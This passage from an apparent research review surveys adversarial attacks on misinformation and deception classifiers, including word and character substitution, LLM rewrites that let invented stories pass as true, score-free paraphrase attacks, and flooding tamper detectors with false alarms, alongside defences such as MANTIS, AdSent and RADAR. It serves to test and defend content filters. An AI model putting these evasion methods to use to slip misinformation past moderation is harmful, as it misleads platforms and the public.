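In 66 of the 80 texts, the change was small or local enough for the original label to hold. In one propaganda text, "homes" became "houses". In another, "their attempt to explain it away" became "their attempt to explained it away", which is clumsy but still clear. In an article about the Syrian war, one mention of "east Aleppo" became "south Aleppo" and nothing else changed. This made the statement wrong but did not change the article's slant.

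Fact-checking classifiers were sensitive to punctuation. One verdict flipped when a question mark replaced a comma after an actor's name. But five of the 20 fact-checking attacks changed something essential, such as a name or a number, while none of the propaganda attacks changed the meaning much. Both tasks use short texts, so the difference probably comes from what the labels depend on. Propaganda labels depend on style, which often stays the same when a synonym replaces a word, whereas the label of a factual claim can depend on a single digit.

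These are the attacker's best results against the weakest classifier, so ordinary attacks will damage the text more. In InCrediblAE, judges looked at a wider range of successful attacks on fact-checking, and only 7% to 14% of those from the three word-replacing teams kept the meaning, compared with 15 of 20 here. The eight rumour threads with large changes also suggest that the 89% success rate in the targeted test may include texts that no longer spread the original rumour.

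A classifier trained to label statements true or false doesn't always check facts. The models that Koenders and colleagues attacked had no evidence to compare the statements with, and they probably relied on wording more than content. CheckList, an attack that changes names, numbers and places and expands or contracts phrases such as "is not", flipped only 3% to 21% of their correct predictions on false statements, while TextFooler flipped at least 92%.

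Reliance on style also causes a failure that attack success rates do not measure. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes attacks that alter the facts in a news article but keep its style. The correct label changes but the classifier's verdict stays the same, so a test that counts flipped verdicts misses the error. The paper also found more false alarms on real news that was poorly written. Making a style-based classifier more stable would not solve either problem, and the paper argues that detectors need to compare claims across sources.

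### Training data

The fact-checking classifiers had the most training data, about 20 times as much as the rumour classifiers, and the hyperpartisan classifiers had the second most. In the untargeted tests, BERT-ATTACK did best on the two tasks with the most training data. In the targeted tests, it did best on rumours, which had the least, and worst on fact-checking. BODEGA therefore provides no clear evidence that more training data makes a classifier more or less robust.

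The four tasks also differ in length, language and labels, so they can hardly show whether the amount of training data explains the different results. The two tasks in the 2021 study have the same problem. The effect of adversarial training in InCrediblAE doesn't follow the amount of data either, since BERT-ATTACK became less effective on propaganda and hyperpartisan news but hardly changed on rumours or fact-checking. A direct test would train one classifier on samples of different sizes from the same task and attack each version.

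The variety of the data may matter as much as the amount. The rumour classifiers trained on only five news events and were tested on a different one. Glenski, Ayton and colleagues found in *Towards Trustworthy Deception Detection* that deception models became significantly less accurate on data from outside their training domain, even without an attacker. A classifier that already has low confidence in its predictions about a new event is probably easier to fool.

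### Social-media language

BERT-ATTACK takes its replacement words from a BERT model trained mostly on well-formed text, so they fit less well in tweets, which contain slang, hashtags, broken sentences and links. The average semantic similarity of BERT-ATTACK's successful attacks was 0.42 on rumours, compared with 0.63 on hyperpartisan news and about 0.7 on the two short-text tasks. Przybyła and colleagues caution that the similarity measure may be unreliable on tweets.

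Informal language doesn't seem to stop attacks by itself. In InCrediblAE, BERT-ATTACK flipped 74% of BERT's verdicts on single tweets about COVID-19 but only 44% on rumour threads. The COVID-19 tweets are shorter and have more balanced classes, and either difference could explain why they were easier to attack.

### Labels for sources instead of texts

In the hyperpartisan task, each article takes its label from the outlet that published it, so changing "east" to "south" can't make the label wrong, and neither can most other edits. This makes it easy for an attacker to produce a valid adversarial example, and partly explains why hyperpartisan news looks so vulnerable.

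Labelling articles by source also makes a classifier more likely to learn features specific to particular outlets. The Aleppo article, for example, opens with "(GPA)", apparently its publisher's mark. If such a mark reveals the label in training, a classifier can use it, and an attacker can delete it without changing the article's argument. BODEGA did not test whether its classifiers relied on such marks. But their F1 scores were only 0.71 to 0.78 even with 60,235 training articles, which suggests that many articles contain no clear sign of their outlet's label.

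### Are character or word attacks stronger?

Word attacks were stronger in every BODEGA task, but *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation* concluded that character attacks do more damage. Koenders and colleagues got a result closer to BODEGA's, with average success rates of 77% for word attacks and 55% for character and mixed attacks. Rates in the character and mixed group ranged from 28% for Pruthi's typos to 68% for BAE, which mainly works on words.

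Much of the conflict between results comes from how much text the attacks changed. In the 2021 study, the character attack damaged about three times as many words as the word attack. In BODEGA, the character attack, DeepWordBug, changed less text than the word attack, BERT-ATTACK. Successful attacks on propaganda sentences changed the equivalent of about 4% of the characters with DeepWordBug and 9% with BERT-ATTACK. On news articles, DeepWordBug changed less than 1%.

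The 2021 study also made its changes at random, whereas BODEGA's programs search for weak spots. DeepWordBug searches little, though. It averaged 27 queries per propaganda sentence, compared with 76 for BERT-ATTACK. Because 27 is hardly more than the number of words in the sentence, DeepWordBug has few queries left for trying different misspellings once it has found the important words.

A more thorough search makes character attacks much stronger. In InCrediblAE, the character changes that TurQUaz found by evolutionary search flipped far more of ordinary BERT's predictions than DeepWordBug did, and on fact-checking they also outperformed BERT-ATTACK.

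The choice of classifier matters too. On fact-checking, DeepWordBug's average of 31% hides an enormous range:

| Attack on fact-checking | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 53% | 9% | 6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 86% | 77% | 83% | 85% |

The Gemma models may have seen many more misspellings in pretraining, and they use a different tokenizer from the other two. Whatever the reason, replacing BERT with Gemma would stop nearly all of these character attacks but provide no added protection against BERT-ATTACK.

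The 2021 models used images as well as text, and without a defence they were about equally vulnerable to both attacks in the 3-way task. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general ranking of the two kinds of attack. The result depends on how much the attacker changes, how well the attacker searches and which model classifies the text.

### Larger models

In 2024, Przybyła and colleagues found that larger language models were usually no harder to fool than BERT. The table shows the BODEGA score of the most successful targeted attack on each classifier, so a lower score is better for the defender.

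| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, was the least robust in every task. Among the three pretrained models, BERT was the most robust except on hyperpartisan news, where Gemma 7B was much better. BERT's lead was largest on fact-checking, where the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT (0.52 vs 0.41).

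That figure compares only the best attack on each model. In the same targeted fact-checking test, five of the eight attack programs scored lower against Gemma 7B than against BERT. DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 27% to 3%, while BERT-ATTACK's rose from 62% to 80%. Comparing the best attacks makes sense because an opponent who can choose among programs will use the one that works. But a platform that mostly sees crude misspellings might be safer with the larger model.

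BERT and the Gemma models differed in fine-tuning method as well as size. Przybyła and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's weights. For the Gemma models, they trained a small set of added weights and stored the rest at reduced numerical precision to save computation. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of fine-tuning method from the effect of model size.

Przybyła and colleagues later tested other attacks, with a 50-query limit, on the same four types of classifier and again found that the larger models were not necessarily more robust. Much more capable models have appeared since 2024, and these results are weak evidence about how robust those models are. BODEGA's code is public and accepts other classifiers, so a developer can run the same attacks on a current model before adopting it.

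### What to measure before choosing a defence

Przybyła and colleagues advise testing every content filter before deployment, with real data and the strongest available attacks. The tests should start with the undefended classifier, because its weaknesses determine which defence is worth adding. The test posts should come from accounts and events absent from the training data. Otherwise, a classifier that has memorised its sources may look more robust than it is.

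Evaluations should report attack success rates separately for caught misinformation and credible posts, since BODEGA's rumour results look reassuring only when the two are combined. With 100 caught posts, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, and with 400 it is about 5. A developer comparing two defences that differ by a few points therefore needs a test set large enough to include hundreds of caught posts.

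The attacks should include at least one thorough character search and one thorough word search, each limited to the number of attempts the platform would allow. Testing at several limits is more useful than testing at one, because a classifier for long articles may withstand 50 queries but fail at 1,000. It also helps to record which posts each attack gets past the classifier, because an attacker can try several programs in turn. *MANTIS*, which rewrites the style, emotion and framing of news separately, is based on the observation that weaknesses differ between articles.

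People then need to read a sample of the successful attacks and decide whether the original label still applies. Their decisions can reverse the priorities among attacks, as they did for fact-checking in InCrediblAE, where altered characters were a greater threat than replaced words.

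## Attackers who probe the classifier or rewrite the whole text

BERT-ATTACK and the other attack programs in BODEGA start from scratch with every text, whereas a propaganda operation that posts every day would reuse what worked before. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, an attack program that does the same. It trains against one classifier, learns which word replacements tend to flip the verdict, and applies this to new texts. The researchers had in mind organisations such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, which can build up expertise about the gaps in a platform's moderation.

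### Practising on one classifier

On fact-checking, XARELLO needed 5 to 7 queries per successful attack, while earlier attacks needed 130 to 150. If social media platforms allow a user 10 to 100 posts a day, even the lowest limit would allow 5 to 7 queries in a day. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model was the most vulnerable of the three types of classifier tested, which also included BERT and the much smaller BiLSTM.

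The figure of 5 to 7 queries excludes those made during practice. For fact-checking, XARELLO went through 3,200 practice texts 20 times, each time making five attempts per text with up to five changes per attempt. Every change requires a query to the classifier, so practice takes between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries unless the attacker stores and reuses answers. XARELLO then saves about 134 queries per text, so it uses fewer queries overall only after roughly 2,400 to 12,000 successful attacks. A large propaganda operation might post that much, but someone annoyed about one blocked post won't.

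An attack here also counts as a success whenever the verdict flips, even if the claim's meaning changes. The word-replacing teams in InCrediblAE kept the meaning in 7% to 14% of their successes. If XARELLO kept it equally rarely, an attacker would need roughly 36 to 100 queries for each altered claim that still made the original point.

What the program has learned can also go out of date. In their later work on attacks with language models, Przybyła and colleagues note that this kind of learning may not be possible if the platform updates its classifier often. That seems likely, but retraining the same pretrained model on mostly the same articles could leave many of the old weaknesses in place.

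### Limits on attempts

The estimate of 10 to 100 posts a day is for one account. At 100 posts a day each, 100 accounts could make 10,287 attempts in about a day, which is the number TextTrojaners needed per propaganda sentence against the adversarially trained RoBERTa. A platform would therefore have to count near-identical submissions across all accounts, which is harder when each attempt is worded differently.

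Query limits can also look stronger than they are if the attack program wasn't designed for them. BERT-ATTACK, for example, used up all 50 queries on a long article before changing a word. Przybyła and colleagues wrote TREPAT to work within such limits. It uses a language model to rephrase parts of the text, then tries out the individual changes. TREPAT did better than the older programs when queries were limited, especially on long news articles.

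### Hiding the score

TREPAT keeps the versions that lower the classifier's score most, so it needs access to the score. A platform can withhold the score, and using an ensemble that returns only votes has a similar effect.

The attacker in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) sees only yes-or-no verdicts. Rewording a whole claim is more likely to flip the verdict than changing a single word, which usually has no effect, so the attacker rewrites larger parts of the claim at each step. This also reduces the number of queries. The attack succeeded 46.92% of the time on average against four misinformation detectors that look up evidence, two from academic research and two real-world services. Hiding a detector's scores is therefore not enough to stop an attacker who rewrites whole phrases.

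Withholding the score still makes sense, because it costs a platform little and many attack programs depend on it.

### Setting off false alarms

Another defence is to run a second program that looks for signs of tampering and sends suspicious posts to a moderator. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions*, for example, swaps rare words for common synonyms and flags the post if the classifier's score changes a lot.

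An attacker can make such a detector useless without fooling the classifier. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) added words to texts so that the detector raised an alarm but the classifier's verdict stayed correct. Moderators would waste time on repeated alarms about posts the classifier had got right, and might eventually ignore the detector or switch it off.

Rusert tested three detectors on news topics and film reviews. Their accuracy fell by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the collection, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. In one case, the frequency-based detector's accuracy fell from 86.5% on unaltered film reviews to 9.1% on altered ones, so it flagged about nine in ten of them.

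These alarms are technically correct, since someone did alter the texts, but a moderator can no longer use them to decide which verdicts to doubt. Rusert's attacker could see the scores of both the classifier and the detector, which a platform would normally hide, and none of the data was misinformation. The size of the effect on a real platform is therefore uncertain.

As a first remedy, Rusert added a check based on the classifier's confidence, which restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. This check may work less well against homoglyphs, which hardly lowered the classifiers' confidence in the 2021 study.

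### Rewriting in ordinary words

A language model can rewrite a whole post in correct, everyday English, so text repair has nothing to correct and character-reading models have no advantage. A rewrite can also remove many cues at once, while a word-replacement program removes them one at a time.

Two studies have measured the effect on true and invented personal stories. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used 243 stories about events the writers remembered and 262 stories that other people had made up from a short summary. GPT-4 models rewrote the invented stories to seem true, and the true stories stayed as they were. The study tested two classifiers, one that counted words and short phrases and one that was a fine-tuned language model. The table shows their accuracy on true and invented stories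 together.

| Invented stories | Word-count classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 78% |
| Rewritten to convince people | 64% | 71% |
| Rewritten to convince people, with advice from research on lying | 65% | 77% |
| Rewritten to convince people who judge by detail | 63% | – |
| Rewritten to fool the word-count classifier | 51% | – |

Rewrites aimed at human readers did little harm to the classifiers. For the last row, the language model received the word-count classifier's ten most important terms and its score for each story, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The classifier was weak to begin with, so the drop is less serious than it sounds. It caught 80% of the invented stories before the attack and 55% afterwards.

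Human readers, too, were fooled only by rewrites aimed at them. Readers who rated stories by their level of detail gave true stories slightly higher ratings than invented ones, by 0.30 standard deviations. The difference was 0.36 with rewrites aimed at the classifier, but it disappeared with rewrites aimed at readers. A platform therefore gains some protection from having people and classifiers judge in different ways, and from keeping secret which words its classifier relies on.

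In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let attackers see the classifier's score after each attempt. The classifier, a newer relative of BERT trained on stories from the same collection, was 78% accurate. People and Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrote stories it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, and had up to ten attempts per story to make it misclassify them. The results covered 223 attacks by people and 278 by Llama, after exclusions for reasons such as a rewrite drifting from the original meaning.

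| Attacker | Invented stories accepted as true | True stories rejected as invented |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama, one plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

The last two rows matter most for platforms. Llama had no feedback on its first attempt, so neither limiting queries nor hiding the classifier's score would have stopped it. The instructions for the plain paraphrase did not mention deception, but more than a third of the invented stories still passed as true. Someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up a false post could get it past a classifier by accident.

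Llama was very good at making lies look true but very poor at making true stories look false. Pfründer and colleagues found that it made much the same changes whatever the instruction, adding signs of real experience and using fewer words about thinking. People increased or reduced these features depending on their goal. The researchers argue that the classifier looks for signs of invention and labels a story true if it finds none, so a thorough rewrite removes the signs it needs to detect a lie.

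Under Llama's attacks, the classifier caught just 9% of the invented stories, but its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random true story as more truthful than a random invented one, so 0.5 is guessing. Almost all the invented stories passed the threshold, but the true stories kept most of their high scores and still usually ranked above them. The 9% is the more useful figure because a platform acts on the threshold.

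The study attacked only one classifier, and personal stories differ from news. A rewrite should have less effect on a system that checks claims against evidence, though the results of *CAMOUFLAGE* suggest that such systems are vulnerable too.

### Changing the tone of the news

News detectors are also sensitive to rewriting. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) used a language model to make real articles more negative and fake ones more positive without changing the facts. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 81% to 60% on PolitiFact, a collection of political news, and from 74% to 58% on GossipCop, which covers celebrities.

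Fake articles were hardest to detect after being rewritten in a neutral tone. Llama 3.1, asked without training for the task whether each article was real or fake, recognised 267 fake articles in GossipCop. It missed 26 of them after a positive rewrite, 34 after a negative one and 128 after a neutral one. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that the model associates neutral writing with professional news agencies. An expert compared ten rewrites of each kind with the originals and found no changed facts in the neutral ones. The negative rewrites were the least faithful, with changed facts in three of the ten, mostly in quotations.

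Jiaying Wu, Jiafeng Guo and Bryan Hooi presented SheepDog, the earliest of the defences against such rewriting, in 2024. It trains RoBERTa on news articles and copies restyled by a language model, so that a publisher's style no longer predicts the label. AdStyle, from Sungwon Park and colleagues in 2025, also targets writing style, but the later comparisons don't include it.

AdSent, the defence from Tahmasebi and colleagues, trains a Llama model on neutral rewrites and rewrites every new article in a neutral tone before classifying it, much as a repair program corrects spelling first. The table gives F1 scores on PolitiFact, in percent. In the style attacks, real news imitates tabloids and fake news imitates outlets such as CNN. The figures for the MANTIS detector come from its own paper.

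| Detector | Original articles | All articles made neutral | Style attacks, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 90 | 83 | 81 |
| AdSent | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| MANTIS | 94 | – | 85 |

SheepDog was designed for style attacks, but AdSent did better on them without training on them. AdSent also uses a different, much larger base model, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The test set has only 90 articles, so a one-point gap between AdSent and MANTIS is about one article.

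AdSent's main drawback is the computing time needed to rewrite every article. In a test on Chinese news, it took 14 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 minutes for MANTIS.

### Training on the worst of six rewrites

Training against one kind of rewrite is a problem if different articles are vulnerable to different kinds. *MANTIS* tested this by changing the style, emotion or framing of GossipCop articles. Framing here means whether an article is presented as public information or as something to react to and share. An untrained Llama model misclassified 41 articles only when the style was changed, 42 only when the emotion was changed and 82 only when the framing was changed.

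The model classified about 885 of the original articles correctly, and at least one of the three changes flipped about 309 of these verdicts. Roughly half of the failures occurred under just one kind of change, so a test of style alone would have missed many of them. But the model was only 56% accurate on the original articles, where guessing gives 50%. Some of its verdicts were probably so uncertain that almost any change could have flipped them.

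The six rewrites used in training cover both directions of each change, such as more and less emotional. For an article *x*, the loss is

λ × *L*(*x*) + (1 − λ) × max *L*(*v*)

where *L* is the usual loss and the maximum is over the six rewrites *v*. The setting λ controls how much the original counts, and was 0.714 for GossipCop. Suppose that the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original and 0.45 on the worst rewrite. The losses are 0.05 and 0.80, and the combined loss is 0.714 × 0.05 + 0.286 × 0.80, or about 0.26. Most of it comes from the rewrite, even though the original has the larger weight.

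*MANTIS* measures robustness by the union attack success rate, the share of correctly classified articles that at least one of the three changes causes the detector to misclassify. The last column of the table combines this rate with accuracy on the originals to estimate how many articles the detector gets right in all four versions.

| Detector on GossipCop | Accuracy, original | Union attack success | Right in all four versions |
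|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 54% | 10.3% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 56% | 34.9% | 36% |
| BERT | 75% | 17.8% | 62% |
| AdSent | 79% | 12.9% | 69% |
| SheepDog | 76% | 8.6% | 70% |
| MANTIS | 79% | 5.1% | 75% |

The union rate fell from 8.61% with SheepDog to 5.06% with MANTIS, or from about 104 flipped articles to 63. The rate can mislead on its own, since Qwen (first row) looks more robust than BERT but is hardly better than guessing. Rewriting is no longer the main source of error for MANTIS, which misclassifies about 21% of the articles before anyone changes them.

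The test is fairly easy for the defence because the same language model wrote the training and test rewrites from the same instructions, and no attacker kept trying new versions until one worked. The style attacks from SheepDog are a harder test because MANTIS had not trained on them, and its F1 fell from 94% to about 85%. A detector trained on English celebrity news also did poorly on Chinese news, with 61% accuracy on the originals and a union rate of 18.8%, though AdSent's rate was higher, at 29.4%.

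### Rewrites that change the facts

All these defences assume that a rewrite keeps the facts. An attacker can also keep the style of a real article and change the facts. In one example, a news report says that the cause of an explosion is not yet known. The fake version blames a badly sealed gas line and cites a city inspector. The fake version still reads like ordinary journalism, so a detector that has learned to ignore style and emotion has few cues left for identifying it.

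*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the detector outside evidence. For each article, the system retrieves the three most similar passages from about 811,000 news articles. In each of five training rounds, a language model writes 500 fake versions of real articles, and the detector trains on them. The system then generates a written explanation of why the detector caught a fake, which the language model uses to write better fakes in the next round.

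The table shows AUC in percent for fakes written by three models. In fixed-attacker training, the detector also trains in rounds, but the model that writes the fakes doesn't improve.

| Training and evidence | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker, with retrieval | 71.4 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| RADAR, without retrieval | 61.7 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| RADAR, with retrieval | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 |

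Retrieval raised AUC by 7 to 15 points, and letting the attacker improve raised it by 3 to 7. Against fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training, RADAR scored about 69 with each of the three models, compared with 63 to 67 for training against a fixed attacker.

Retrieval helps only when there is relevant evidence to find, however. It added 9 to 11 points when the retrieved passages shared more wording with the article, but made no difference when they shared little. This is a serious limit for breaking news, where a false report may appear before any reliable one. Ma and colleagues tested only one collection of news, and an AUC of 75 is far too low for a platform to remove articles automatically.

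### Credible text changes too

Honest users also alter text when they make typos, run drafts through a translator or a chatbot, or copy text that contains invisible characters. A test that alters only the misinformation, as the spam tests altered only the spam, does not measure the false alarms these users would face.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) shows how large this error can be in detecting machine-written text. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on two collections. The usual test alters the machine-written texts and compares them with untouched human ones. With this test, the attack seemed to improve the detector's AUC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and attack, and 31 of these improvements were statistically significant. When Shill and Nandi altered the human texts in the same way, no significant improvement remained.

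Invisible characters had the most extreme effect. One detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, had an AUC of 0.75 on unaltered text and 0.996 in the usual test. When both classes of text were altered, its AUC was 0.58. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, it flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters. Deleting the characters before running the detector brought the false alarm rate back to 1%.

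Repair can also cause false alarms if it covers too many characters. A table of 47 look-alike characters did not increase false alarms on unaltered human text for any of the nine detectors. The full Unicode list, with 1,861 entries, increased them for four.

False alarms of this kind also occur in misinformation detection. When Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote all GossipCop articles in a neutral tone, SheepDog labelled 93% of the real articles as fake, along with 96% of the fake ones. A test on fake articles alone would have shown only the high detection rate. The result may depend on the rewriting model, since SheepDog was still 76% accurate in *MANTIS*, which used a different model and different changes of tone.

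In the RADAR experiments, every fake article came from a language model and every real one was an untouched news report, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise machine-written text. This can't explain most of its success, because AUC was much lower without retrieval. A good control would be real articles that a language model had rewritten without changing the facts.

Rewriting can also cause the opposite kind of error. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, a plain paraphrase caused almost no false alarms on true stories but let many invented ones through. Developers can't tell in advance which error a rewrite will cause, so they have to test altered versions of both true and invented stories at the same fixed threshold.

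In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 posts are misinformation and 950 are credible. A classifier catches 45 of the 50 under attack and flags 1% of unaltered credible posts, so the expected number of false alarms in a one-sided test is about 10. If 190 of the credible posts have been rewritten by a chatbot and the classifier flags half of those, it raises about 103 false alarms, and more than two thirds of the posts it flags are credible.
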